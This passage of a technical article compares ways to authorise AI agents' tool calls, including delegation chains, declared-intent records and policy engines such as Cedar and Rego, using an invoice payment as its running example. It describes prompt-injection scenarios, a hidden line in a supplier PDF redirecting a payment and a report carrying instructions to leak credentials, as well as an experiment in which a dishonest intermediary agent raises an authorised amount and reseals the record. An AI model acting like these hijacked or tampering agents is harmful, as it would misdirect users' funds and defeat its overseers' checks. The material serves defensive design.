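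In *AIP* (March 2026), Prakash points out that a program needs K to check a macaroon and can also use K to forge one. This may be acceptable when a single payment tool does the checking, but it is much less so when a dozen tools and several agents along the way all need to check. The calculation also leaves no evidence of who added which line, so a macaroon on its own records the limits but not the request chain.

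Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so anyone can check a token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to forge one. Its restrictions are rules in Datalog, a small logic language, so they can express conditions such as "this tool, before noon, if the delegator is internal".

AIP, Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, uses Biscuit tokens and adds identities for the agents and ways to attach the token to MCP and A2A messages. The token consists of blocks. The person who starts the work, or a system acting for them, signs the first, which sets the outer limits. Each agent that delegates then appends a signed block with its own name, the recipient, narrower limits and a reason. In outline:

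```text
Block 0, signed by the accounts system
  for Mara: create_payment, up to EUR 2,000, at most 3 delegations

Block 1, signed by the planning agent
  to the payment agent: create_payment, up to EUR 1,200
  reason: "pay Holm invoice 4471"
```

The payment tool checks the signatures and the expiry time, counts the delegations, and tests the call against the rules in all the blocks together. A block that would widen an earlier limit fails. When the work is finished, the payment agent can add a final block with the result, but this is only the agent's own report unless someone else countersigns it.

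The tool's owner has to obtain and trust the key that signed the first block. In AIP, an agent's identity can be a web address under its operator's domain, where the operator publishes the key. Trust in the chain then also depends on whoever controls the domain.

AIP treats a budget as a ceiling for the token and keeps no running total, and nothing in the token prevents a program from presenting it again before it expires. Without further precautions, the payment agent could pay Holm's EUR 1,200 twice with the same token. AIP also requires every block to give a reason but checks only that the field isn't empty, so a single full stop would pass.

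Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, 100 times each:

- calling a tool outside the delegated scope
- delegating more often than the first block allows
- using an expired token
- checking a token against the wrong key
- leaving the reason empty
- altering the token

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token without a delegation chain stopped four of the six kinds of attack. It missed the excess delegation and the empty reason, but both break rules that AIP introduced, so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. One person designed the protocol, chose the attacks and ran the tests. Repeating each attack a hundred times adds little, since the same check on the same kind of bad input should give the same answer every time. The tests didn't include reuse of a valid token, which Prakash acknowledges AIP doesn't prevent before the token expires.

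The overhead measurements are easier to accept. Each delegation adds 340–380 bytes, and a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond to check. In calls to an MCP server on the same machine, AIP added 0.22 milliseconds in its compact form, which has no chain, and 0.18 milliseconds in its chained form. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol took about 2.4 milliseconds out of 2.7 seconds. The model spent almost all the rest generating text.

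Prakash supports the need for such a protocol by citing a 2025 scan in which the security firm Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. That can't be true of MCP servers in general, since Huang and colleagues classed many servers in their larger sample as secure.

### What happened when researchers attacked a chain

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, November 2026) reports a more revealing experiment. The three researchers, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tested a chain they had built for a made-up medical reimbursement. A client program starts a claim, and a patient agent passes it to a hospital agent, which passes it to an insurance agent. The insurance agent decides whether to pay, much like the payment tool in Mara's case.

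They built the system in four configurations, each with one more layer of protection. They ran each 100 times without an attack and measured the time it spent on security checks and the size of the message:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: the plain workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed details about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
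| C2 | A protected record of the original authorisation and the path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A new signature by the sender on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C1 and C3 establish who is calling now, and C2 establishes what authority the request inherited. The researchers keep these separate because either can be valid without the other. The hospital agent may sign a request correctly but attach an authorisation that doesn't cover it, or somebody may attach a real authorisation to a forged request.

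To protect the C2 record, the prototype computes a hash of the authorisation, a short value that changes if anyone alters the amount, the payee or another detail. It puts this hash into the record with the path and the expiry time, and authenticates the record with an HMAC. The request and the authorisation each have a one-time number. The insurance agent stores the numbers it has accepted, so a freshly signed request can't reuse an old authorisation. This prevents Holm from collecting twice, which AIP might allow.

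The researchers then tried 15 attacks, and the prototype rejected 14. It rejected a sender posing as another, and changes to the request text, the caller's details and the authorisation record. It also rejected changes to any of five details of the authorisation (the amount, the payee, the insurance cover, the treatment or the permitted action). The other attacks it rejected were adding an agent to the path, changing the destination, using expired authority, and reusing an old request or authorisation.

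In the attack that succeeded, Donno and colleagues added the right to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient agent had delegated to the hospital agent, and the path check accepted it. The check compares the names and the destination with expected values, but it doesn't compare the scope of one step with that of the next. That comparison is the fourth item on the OIDC-A checklist, and the prototype left it out. The researchers tested the path check in isolation, and an outsider without the HMAC key couldn't have carried out the attack on the full system.

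In a separate experiment, an attack did get through the whole system. All the agents that create or check the C2 record share one HMAC key. The researchers assumed that the hospital agent was dishonest and had this key and its own signing key, as it would in normal operation. The hospital agent received an authorisation for up to EUR 120 and changed the amount to EUR 9,000. It then recomputed the hash, added its own step to the path, resealed the record with the shared key and signed a new request. The insurance agent ran all its checks and accepted the claim.

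The cryptography worked as designed. A valid HMAC proves that someone with the key produced the record, and the hospital agent had the key. It doesn't prove that the amount is still the one the patient agent set. If Mara's company used the same design, the payment agent could change EUR 1,200 to EUR 12,000, and the planning agent's name would still be in the path as though it had agreed to the new amount.

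Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's own signature, having each agent sign its delegation, or using tokens that intermediaries can only narrow, such as macaroons. Macaroons would help only if the hospital agent did not need the secret key, K. An agent that has to check a macaroon before passing it on needs K, and could then use it to write a new macaroon for EUR 9,000. Public-key designs such as Biscuit avoid this, because an agent can check the earlier blocks without being able to rewrite them.

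The chain has a weakness even before the hospital agent is involved. The client program starts the claim, but the patient agent writes the authorisation, and the step from the user to the patient agent is only a symbolic entry. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, the user's grant is missing. The prototype therefore protects what the first agent recorded, but has no evidence that the user agreed to it.

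The added time is small compared with running a language model, although the slowest 5% of the C3 runs took more than 13 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and any storage. The path was fixed in advance, and the researchers didn't deal with how agents get, replace or cancel their keys. The lists of used numbers disappear when a program restarts, and nobody tested what happens if two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, though both events are ordinary for a payment tool running on several machines. The researchers also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the prototype rejected all 500 attempts. Unlike Prakash, they warn that this confirms how fixed checks behave on fixed inputs and can't be used to estimate how many attacks the system would detect.

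### What a valid chain proves

If every signature is valid, the tool has good evidence that the holders of certain keys, or an issuer the tool's owner trusts, recorded these hand-overs with these limits, and that nobody without a key has altered the record since. This evidence is enough to stop Jon, provided the first entry comes from his login and not from an agent's description of him.

A valid chain doesn't prove that Mara asked for this payment. Suppose she and Jon are using the assistant at the same time, so the planning agent has a token for each of them. If a bug makes the agent attach Mara's token to Jon's request, the payment tool receives a chain that begins with Mara and passes every check. If the planning agent signed the message, as in C3, the signature would show that the agent sent it but not who typed it. Mara could solve this by signing the payee and the amount on her own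 device, but she would then have to confirm every payment, which brings back the problem of approval by reflex.

The chain also doesn't prove that the caller is the token's rightful holder. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one gets the chain with it. Some designs tie the token to a key that the caller must prove it has. This stops someone who has stolen only the token, but not someone who has taken over the payment agent and its key.

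An accurate chain can also leave out whoever had the most influence on the request, because it lists only the programs that received authority and used it. If the planning agent asks an outside agent for advice and follows it, the chain doesn't include the adviser. It also doesn't include whoever wrote Holm's PDF, even if a line in that document determined where the money went.

Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's content from their draft, and Prakash excludes agents that do harm within the limits they were given. A fraudulent invoice that changes only the bank account would therefore get through, because the chain behind the payment is genuine. To refuse the payment, the tool would need a record of which account Mara meant to pay.

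## What is a request's declared intent, and who declares it?

A declared intent is the record of what a request is meant to achieve, and it may contain details that the user didn't give. For example, Mara asked the assistant to pay invoice 4471 but didn't mention a bank account, so software had to work out where to send the money. A tool's owner needs to know where such details came from before the tool relies on the record.

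Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, set aside the user's state of mind, which no program can observe, and distinguish three things:

- Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it in a trusted message. Here it is Mara's sentence.
- Inferred intent is what a program takes that sentence to mean, such as one payment of EUR 1,200, today, to Holm's usual account.
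- Authorised intent is the part of the inferred intent that standing policy also permits. Mara may make payments of up to EUR 2,000, so nothing drops out.

If Jon types the same sentence, the program infers the same payment, but his authorised intent is empty because he has no payment rights. If Mara asks for two invoices, one for EUR 1,200 and one for EUR 2,600, only the smaller payment remains in her authorised intent.

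Zhu and Wang write the rule behind this as:

```text
P_session(u)  ⪯  P_static(a)
```

Here u is the user's request and a is the application through which the agent works. The left side is what the agent may do for this request, the right side is what it may do in general, and ⪯ means "permits no more than". A request can therefore only reduce the agent's authority.

The rule doesn't protect against a misreading of the request. Suppose Holm has three unpaid invoices that come to EUR 1,900, and the program infers that Mara wants to settle them all. Policy permits each payment, so the authorised intent includes two that she didn't ask for. Zhu and Wang accept this limit. Their system keeps an agent within standing policy however badly the program misreads the request, but the program must read the request correctly for the system to hold the agent to what the user asked for.

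They also let the program read only the user's authenticated message and trusted details about the request when it builds the record. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory may influence the agent's plan but can't add anything to the record. So the white-on-white line in Holm's PDF can't put a new account number into the declared intent. The number has to come from somewhere else, such as the company's list of suppliers. This would stop the fraudulent invoice that changes only the account, which a valid request chain lets through. It wouldn't help with a new supplier, whose account isn't on the list yet.

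The request "Pay whatever is due this week" needs a further step because Mara can't name the invoices in advance. Zhu and Wang would use two records. The first permits the agent to find the invoices and show them to her. She gets the second, which permits payment, only after she has picked specific invoices.

### How intent differs from scope, purpose and plan

| | For invoice 4471 | What it leaves open |
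|---|---|---|
| Scope | payments.create | Which payment, to whom and how often |
| Purpose | Supplier payments | Which supplier and which invoice |
| Declared intent | Pay Holm EUR 1,200 for invoice 4471, once | How to get it done |
| Plan | Find the invoice, check for duplicates, hand over the payment, call create_payment | Whether the agent may do any of it |

A token's scope can stay the same long after the task has ended. If Mara discovers at noon that a colleague has already paid Holm, the payment agent's token still permits payments. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, draft of July 2026) points out that no part of OAuth checks whether the agent is still pursuing the task that the user approved, even if every token is valid and every call is within its scope.

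McGuinness gives the agent's plan no authority. If the invoice lookup fails, the agent can try another route without new approval, as long as that route stays within what Mara approved. But adding a step to the plan gives the agent no new permission, even if it decides it must first raise its own payment limit.

### Purpose in database privacy

Purpose has a longer history in access control. Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* starts from the privacy policies that companies give their customers. In a typical policy, the company promises to use personal details for billing but doesn't specify which employees may see them. Ordinary access control specifies who may do what to which record, but not for what purpose.

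Byun and Li give both data and requests a purpose. The data's intended purpose sets out what people may use it for, and a request's access purpose is the reason for that access. The database compares the two and refuses access if the access purpose doesn't fit the intended purpose.

To make the comparison possible, a company arranges its purposes in a tree. For Mara's employer, it might look like this:

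```text
general
    payments
        supplier payments
        refunds
    audit
    marketing
        email offers
```

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited ones, P. The purposes that count as permitted are:

```text
permitted  =  A↓  −  P↕
```

A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. Suppose the company allows Holm's bank details for "general" and prohibits them for "marketing". A request for "supplier payments" succeeds and one for "email offers" fails. A request for "general" also fails, because general use would include marketing, so nobody can get round a prohibition by stating a vaguer purpose.

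The harder problem is to find out what a request is really for. Byun and Li consider three methods:

1. The user states the purpose.
2. The company registers each program with a purpose. This doesn't suit complex programs that use data for several purposes, and so would rule out most AI agents.
3. The system infers the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department looks up a customer's address in working hours, they are probably shipping something. But it may be difficult to infer purposes both accurately and efficiently.

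In one database design, users state their purpose at the end of a query, as in "FOR marketing". Relying on this statement alone would require complete trust in the user, so the database also checks whether the user's role permits that purpose. Administrators can add conditions, such as office hours.

Jon could state "supplier payments", but his role doesn't permit that purpose. Mara's role does, but this shows only that she is allowed to have that purpose, not that she has it now. If she can also state "audit", the database has to accept whichever she picks. An AI agent that states its own purpose creates the same problem, and somebody may also have tricked it.

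A purpose such as "supplier payments" fits every invoice the company receives, so the declaration must be narrower to confine an agent to invoice 4471. Designers have tried several forms of narrower declaration.

### Free text and fixed labels

The simplest declaration is a sentence:

```text
Pay Holm's invoice 4471, EUR 1,200.
```

A program can check that the sentence is there and, if somebody signed it, that it hasn't changed. But the program has to interpret the sentence to compare it with the payee and amount in a tool call.

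Miller (2026), in the April draft *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, rules out free text for this reason and two others. Two systems may store the same sentence with different spacing or line endings, so they can't reliably compute the same hash from it. Free text also lets the user sign something ambiguous, which later agents must interpret, whereas a form with fields makes the user settle the meaning before signing.

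*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, draft of August 2026), a protocol for authorising agents, states intent in natural language. An agent proposes a "mission" to a person server, a service that represents the user. When the agent later needs access to something, the person server gives the mission, the history and the agent's justification to a human or an AI, who decides whether to grant it. Hardt intends this for decisions that nobody can reduce to fixed rules. *AAuth Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft, takes the idea of a mission from a military doctrine in which commanders set an objective and its limits, then let a unit work out the rest without asking permission at every step.

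Such a judge might notice that Holm has never charged more than EUR 300, even though no rule checks for this. But if the judge is an AI, a language model is again making the decision, and the outcome is no longer predictable.

An intent stated only in the model's prompt is weaker still. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe a user who gives an agent a credit card number and a budget in the prompt, then asks it to book a flight. The booking service never receives the budget, so it can't enforce it. South and colleagues would rather store the card securely and have the service enforce an explicit spending limit.

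A label from a fixed list avoids interpretation altogether:

```text
intent: pay_bill
```

The program only has to check whether the label is on the tool's list of accepted labels. But "pay_bill" describes a EUR 12,000 payment to a fraudster just as well as Holm's EUR 1,200 payment.

### Structured records

OAuth has a standard way to put the missing details into fields. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let a program send a detailed record where it would otherwise send a scope. Their main example is a bank transfer, so Holm's invoice fits almost without changes:

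```json
{ "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00" },
  "creditorName": "Holm",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02...8603" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4471" }
```

The "type" field determines which other fields may appear. The authorisation server must refuse any record that has an unknown type or field, an invalid value or a missing required field. The server shows Mara the details and, if she consents, issues a token tied to them. The payment tool can then check the call's payee, account and amount individually against the details she approved.

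Comparing two records is harder, and attenuation requires it when one agent passes authority to another. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard method, because the meaning of the fields varies. The right to write may include the right to read at one service but be separate from it at another. Values in the common fields also apply in every combination, so a record that lists two actions and two locations permits all four pairings. A developer who wants only two of them has to send two records.

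The parties must also know the record types beforehand. The standard has no metadata to describe them, so programs depend on separate agreements with each server (Zehavi, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, draft of June 2026).

For a single invoice, the permission and the task are nearly the same thing. They come apart when a task needs several permissions over several days, because the records list what the agent may do but not the job it is doing. McGuinness adds a record of the job, called a Mission Intent. In the format that *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission* (2026) uses for a different task, Mara's would look like this:

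```json
{ "goal": "Pay Holm's invoice 4471",
  "objects": ["invoice 4471", "Holm's account on file"],
  "constraints": ["EUR 1,200", "one payment only"],
  "success_criteria": ["payment accepted"],
  "mission_expiry": "2026-11-25T18:00:00Z" }
```

The authorisation server works out from this what the agent needs to be able to do, and writes it as a Rich Authorization Request:

```json
{ "type": "mission_resource_access",
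  "resource": "payment-tool",
  "actions": ["create_payment"],
  "constraints": { "payee": "Holm", "invoice": "4471",
                   "max_eur": 1200 } }
```

Once somebody approves the mission, the server stores separate hashes of the task and the permissions. Each token it issues for the mission identifies that mission and contains the approved permissions or a narrower set. If Mara cancels the mission, the server issues no more tokens for it. Existing tokens may still work until they expire, and cancelling doesn't reverse a completed payment.

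The payment tool enforces only the derived permissions. McGuinness explicitly excludes any further check on whether an action serves the mission's purpose. The goal is for the people who approve or audit the task. The tool therefore can't enforce any detail that the server drops while deriving the permissions. In the example above, the server dropped "one payment only", so the derived record wouldn't stop the agent from paying Holm twice. McGuinness also leaves the method of derivation open, so two vendors could derive different permissions from the same mission.

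### Signed hashes and payment mandates

Miller's ZTIP adds a hash of the user's declaration to the token, which lets the tool check that the two belong together. The declaration has a required action and scope, and may also have a target and constraints:

```json
{ "action": "transfer_funds",
  "scope": { "actions": ["write"],
             "tools": ["create_payment"],
             "rate_limit": { "max": 1, "window_seconds": 86400 } },
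  "target": "Holm invoice 4471",
  "constraints": { "amount_max_eur": 1200 } }
```

A program first rewrites this in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, and then computes the hash:

```text
intent_hash = base64url( SHA-256( standard form ) )
```

The token contains a SHA-256 hash of the declaration, encoded in base64url so that it is safe to send over the web. The user, or whoever starts the request, signs the declaration. The tool recomputes the hash from the declaration and must refuse the call if the result doesn't match the hash in the token.

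A matching hash shows that the declaration is intact, but ZTIP also requires the tool to check that the call is within the declared scope for tool, type of action and kinds of data. The target is only a description for people to read. A tool must ignore any constraint it doesn't recognise unless local policy requires it to understand that constraint.

This leaves a serious gap. Suppose a misled payment agent, under the declaration above, asks create_payment to send EUR 12,000. The hash matches, and the declaration allows both the tool and the write action. If the payment tool doesn't recognise "amount_max_eur", it can make the payment and still comply with the draft. Miller's claim that an injected instruction won't match the signed intent holds only if the instruction asks for a different tool, action or kind of data, or if the tool recognises the constraints. The OAuth record is safer here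 because its server must refuse any field it doesn't recognise.

Miller warns about a related weakness. ZTIP has no common list of operations, so somebody has to classify create_payment as a "write". If they label it "read" by mistake, all the signatures remain valid and the payment passes the check even though the user never allowed it.

In shopping and payments by AI agents, a signed declaration is usually called a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as launched in September 2025, has two that fit Mara's case. A cart mandate records the user's approval of exact goods at an exact price. An intent mandate sets limits in advance, such as a maximum price, for purchases the agent will make while the user is away. Holm's invoice has a known payee and amount, so it resembles the cart. "Pay whatever is due this week" would need something like the intent mandate, and a program would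 again have to turn Mara's words into limits. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, ties the shopper's identity and instructions to the resulting transaction in a record the parties can check later.

Agentic JWT, a token format that Abhishek Goswami proposed in 2025, ties an action to the user's intent and, if required, to a step in a workflow. It also identifies the agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration, so a tool could refuse a payment agent whose built-in instructions somebody had changed. But the hash would stay the same if a document the agent read during the task misled it.

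### A rule that a policy engine can run

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, a draft of March 2026, have the agent write its declaration as a working rule. They use Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. For the Holm payment, the rule could be:

```text
package agent
allow {
  input.transaction.payee    == "Holm"
  input.transaction.invoice  == "4471"
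  input.transaction.currency == "EUR"
  input.transaction.amount   <= 1200
}
```

The agent sends the rule to the authorisation server, which shows Mara a description of the operation. If she approves, the server registers the rule and issues a token that refers to it. The engine can then apply the rule to each call and get a yes or a no, without interpreting anything. The rule still allows a second payment of EUR 1,200, because it checks each transaction separately.

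Few accounts clerks can read Rego, so Mara approves a sentence that may differ from the rule the engine enforces. The two differ in Liu and colleagues' own example, where a user asks the agent to add something cheap to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The consent screen offers to add items under $50 to the cart until 23:59. The token's expiry time enforces the deadline, but the rule tests only whether the amount is at most 50. It doesn't mention a cart, so an engine that relied on the rule alone would also let the agent spend up to $50.

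The user didn't mention $50 either. The agent interpreted "cheap" that way. Liu and colleagues want an audit trail that shows such steps, from the user's words to the final operation. But their agent sends its proposal without those words, and may choose whether to include a reference to them. If it leaves the reference out, an auditor can see which sentence the user approved but not what they originally asked for.

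### Who vouches for the declaration?

Mara could vouch for it herself by signing the details on her own device. Miller's scheme starts with a signature from the person or trusted program that began the request. To avoid asking the user to sign at every turn of a long conversation, Miller suggests that the user sign a broad intent for the whole session and a trusted planning program sign a narrower one for each turn. An attacker who takes over that program can't exceed the broad intent, but can choose which tools to call within it and with what arguments. Miller therefore advises against this arrangement for financial transfers.

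An authorisation server can provide evidence of her consent instead. In Liu and colleagues' design, the server displays the operation on a screen it controls, then signs a record of the text, the click and the time. The agent can't forge this record. It is good evidence that somebody logged in as Mara approved the text, but the agent proposed the operation that the text describes. If the assistant misread her request as an order to pay all three of Holm's invoices, she has a chance to notice when she reads the screen.

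McGuinness allows the approver to be someone other than the user, such as an administrator, and records both. This could give Jon a legitimate way to get an invoice paid. He would make the request, and Mara would approve it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent declares the intent and nobody confirms it. Prakash's AIP accepts a single full stop as a reason, but a better-written reason isn't much better evidence. A model that has followed the hidden line in Holm's PDF will declare "pay_bill", because it is treating the payment as a bill. The declaration only shows what the model wrote, so it gives no assurance that the model is behaving well.

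An intent supplied by the model can still be useful as a commitment. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) has the model supply the intent but doesn't treat it as proof of anything. Its policy engine checks that the tool accepts the stated purpose, then writes that purpose into a short-lived token so that the agent can't use the token for an unrelated one.

Declared intent can stop a misled agent only if the tool compares it with the call itself. If the tool only asks the model for its purpose again, the model can repeat its first answer. A detailed declaration gives the tool more to compare. Suppose the planning agent declares a payment of EUR 1,200 to Holm's account on file before anyone opens the PDF, and the payment agent receives a token for exactly that. The hidden line may then cause the payment agent to try to send EUR 12,000 elsewhere, but the token doesn't cover that payment.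 The agent would have to make a new declaration, which would leave a record that contradicts the first, and the policy engine could refuse it or ask Mara.

If the agent reads the PDF first, it can declare a payment of EUR 1,200 to the fraudster's account. A tool that compares the call only with this declaration will find that they match.

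## How does a policy engine decide from the chain and the intent?

The policy engine has to check the declaration together with the request chain and the company's own rules, because a declaration can match a call that shouldn't be allowed. For example, Jon can truthfully declare that he wants to pay Holm even if he isn't allowed to.

### The order of the checks

For the Holm payment, the enforcement point and the policy engine would between them go through these steps:

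1. Verify the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient.
2. Check that the chain has no gaps, isn't too long and ends with the program now calling.
3. Compute the authority that remains after the hand-overs. Mara's limit is EUR 2,000 and the payment agent's is EUR 50,000, so EUR 2,000 remains.
4. Compare the operation and its arguments with the intent record. Both contain invoice 4471, Holm's account on file and EUR 1,200.
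5. Apply the rules of whoever owns the tool. The finance department might refuse any payment to an account that changed in the past week.
6. Return an answer, which is to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.
7. Log the answer, the facts behind it and the reason.

A request has to pass every check, so changing the order of the checks can't turn a refusal into a permission. The order does affect how long a decision takes and which reason the log records for a refusal. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports that verifying a signature takes about 0.09 milliseconds, while having a language model judge whether a prompt is safe takes 150 to 500 milliseconds. Its design runs optional checks like the latter last, so a model can refuse a request that the fixed rules allowed but can't override their refusal.

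The engine's decision also depends on where the facts come from. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes claims in a signed token, which the language model can't change, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. In the Holm payment, Mara's name comes from the token and her limit from the company's records. The amount and the account come from the model, so the engine has to check them against something else. If the enforcement point also took Mara's limit from the call, a misled model could raise it.

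A program that decides in one place and logs in another can end up with a log that doesn't match its decisions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, creates the decision and the log entry in the same branch of its code. It also puts the log entry's identifier into the token it issues, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the decision that allowed it.

### Combining the limits along a chain

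The third step needs a rule for combining the permissions of the principals in the chain. There are four main candidates:

- **Last actor only:** the request may do whatever the payment agent may do.
- **Union:** it may do whatever anyone in the chain may do.
- **Intersection:** it may do only what everyone in the chain may do.
- **Intersection with a stated exception:** the same, except that a trusted service may do one specified thing that the user may not.

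To see why anyone would want the exception, suppose the payment agent looks through all the company's past payments for duplicates before it pays. Mara may see only the payments she made herself. With the payment agent's limit at EUR 50,000, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Mara asks for a payment | Jon asks for a payment | Duplicate check for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor only | Up to EUR 50,000 | Up to EUR 50,000 | Allowed |
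| Union | Up to EUR 50,000 | Up to EUR 50,000 | Allowed |
| Intersection | Up to EUR 2,000 | Nothing | Refused |
| Intersection with an exception for the duplicate check | Up to EUR 2,000 | Nothing | Allowed |

The first two rules differ only when the user has more authority than the agent. If a finance director who may pay EUR 80,000 makes the request, the last-actor rule allows EUR 50,000 and the union allows EUR 80,000. The union can also grow with every agent that joins the chain, which is the opposite of attenuation.

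Plain intersection stops Jon, but it also stops the duplicate check, which protects the company. It would likewise stop Hardy's compiler from writing to its statistics file. The exception for the duplicate check should also limit what the payment agent returns. The agent can tell Mara "no duplicate found" without revealing anything she shouldn't know, but returning the matching records would let her read other people's payments.

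The table leaves out the planning agent. If that agent has no payment rights because it only plans, a strict intersection would cut everyone's limit to zero, and nobody could pay a bill through the assistant. One solution is to give the planning agent a separate right to pass on payment requests, without letting it make payments itself.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) require every action by an agent to pass two tests, one against the agent's own identity and one against the authority it has inherited through delegation. They store delegations as relations between people, agents and resources, and add them to a company's existing access rules without rewriting those rules. A relation can be conditional. For example, an email agent may read an employee's mailbox only inside the company network. The engine looks up the relations when a request arrives, so if Mara moves to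 marketing at noon, the company can end her payment rights by deleting one relation, even though her token is still valid.

Rajagopalan and Rao use intersection throughout. In MAPL, their policy language, a policy consists of allowed operations (R), prohibited operations (D) and constraints (C), and two policies combine like this:

```text
allowed      =  R1 ∩ R2
prohibited   =  D1 ∪ D2
constraints  =  the stricter of C1 and C2
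```

The engine combines the caller's policies, set for the company, the department and the team, with the tool's policies. If Mara's team has a limit of EUR 2,000 and the payment tool has one of EUR 50,000, the engine applies the lower limit. The researchers prove that adding a policy can never widen what a request may do.

But a missing policy adds no restrictions in MAPL. This helps with the planning agent, because the company doesn't have to write a payment policy for it, but it is dangerous with Jon. If he joined yesterday and nobody has written a policy for interns, only the company's base policy and the tool's own policy apply to him. The sample base policy in the paper lets any logged-in user use every tool and blocks only access to credentials, so Jon could pay up to EUR 50,000. A company using MAPL would need a much stricter base policy.

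MAPL also has no exceptions, because an override would break the proofs. Administrators instead create temporary groups, such as one that gives two hours of emergency access with the security chief's approval. Intersecting another policy can only remove permissions, so such a group helps only if its policy replaces a stricter one. This may work well for emergencies, but it is awkward for a duplicate check that every payment needs.

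The language does have a way to enforce the order of steps. When a service finishes a step, it signs a record, called an attestation, which a later policy can require. The payment tool could require an attestation that the duplicate check has taken place, instead of relying on the agent's word. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that other policy languages lack this feature. But an engine that uses another language could still check such a record if the enforcement point verified it first and passed on the result.

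They also claim that MAPL reduces the number of policies for M users and N tools from M × N to about log M + N. For 1,000 employees and 200 tools, that would cut the number from 200,000 to about 203. But the logarithm gives the number of levels in a company's hierarchy, and each level can contain many groups that need their own policies. With ten people to a team and ten teams to a department, 1,000 employees make up 100 teams and 10 departments. With one policy for each of those groups, one for the whole company and 200 for the tools, the total is up to 311, which is still a large saving.

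In their tests, the system blocked every attack and refused no legitimate request in 174 cases. The cases repeat 11 attack patterns, in 18 variants, across different agent frameworks and settings, so they are less varied than 174 distinct cases would be. The researchers also wrote both the attacks and the policies, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the system. In one test, a financial report contained hidden instructions to leak credentials, and the system refused because a rule barred any file path containing the word "credential". That rule wouldn't protect a password file called notes.txt, though another rule restricting outside connections might stop the agent from sending the file anywhere. When none of the checks used a language model, the system added less than a millisecond to calls to a tool on the same machine.

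### A policy for the Holm payment

Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules, refuses everything by default. A "permit" policy can allow a request, and a "forbid" policy overrides any number of permits. The order of the policies makes no difference. A permit for supplier payments might look like this:

```text
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"create_payment",
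  resource == Tool::"payments"
)
when {
  context.chain_ok &&
  context.call.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.call.amount  <= principal.limit &&
  context.call.amount  <= context.agent_limit &&
  context.call.invoice == context.intent.invoice &&
  context.call.account == context.intent.account &&
  context.call.amount  == context.intent.amount
};
```

The principal is the person at the start of the verified chain, and `principal.limit` is that person's limit in the company's records. `context.call` contains the arguments the model wrote, including the account that will receive the money. `context.intent` is the declared intent, which was recorded before any agent opened the invoice and includes the account number from the company's list of suppliers. `context.chain_ok` is the result of the second step.

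We can run three cases through it. In the first, Mara asks for the payment. In the second, Jon asks for the same payment. In the third, Mara asks again, but text hidden in the PDF causes the payment agent to request EUR 9,000 for another payee.

| Condition | Mara | Jon | Mara, after the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain is complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The currency is euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
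| The amount is within the user's limit | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| The amount is within the agent's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice matches the intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The account matches the intent | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The amount matches the intent | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| **Decision** | **Allow** | **Deny** | **Deny** |

Mara's payment goes ahead because every condition holds. Jon's fails only because his own limit is zero. His declared intent is accurate and his chain is genuine, so a policy that checked only those would have allowed the payment.

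The third request fails three conditions, any one of which would have been enough to stop it. Mara's limit comes first in the policy, so the chain alone would have stopped this payment. The intent record matters more when the attacker asks for an amount within Mara's limit. If the hidden text asked for EUR 1,200 to the other account, only the account condition would fail. If it asked for EUR 1,900 to Holm's real account, only the last condition would fail.

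Repeating Mara's genuine call would also get a yes, because Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls.

The owner of the payment tool can add a rule about the middle of the chain. This one bars payments that an outside firm's agent helped to arrange:

```text
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.outside_agent };
```

It would stop Mara's payment even though the permit allows it, if the company had hired an outside planning agent.

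Cedar leaves out loops so that decisions stay fast and software can analyse the rules. A Cedar policy therefore can't go through a chain of unknown length entry by entry, and the enforcement point has to do that and supply `chain_ok` and `outside_agent` as facts. Open Policy Agent can do it in the policy itself. With a list of hand-overs in which "sub" delegates and "aud" receives, a rule in its language, Rego, could look for a gap:

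```text
broken if {
  some i, step in input.chain
  i > 0
  step.sub != input.chain[i - 1].aud
}
```

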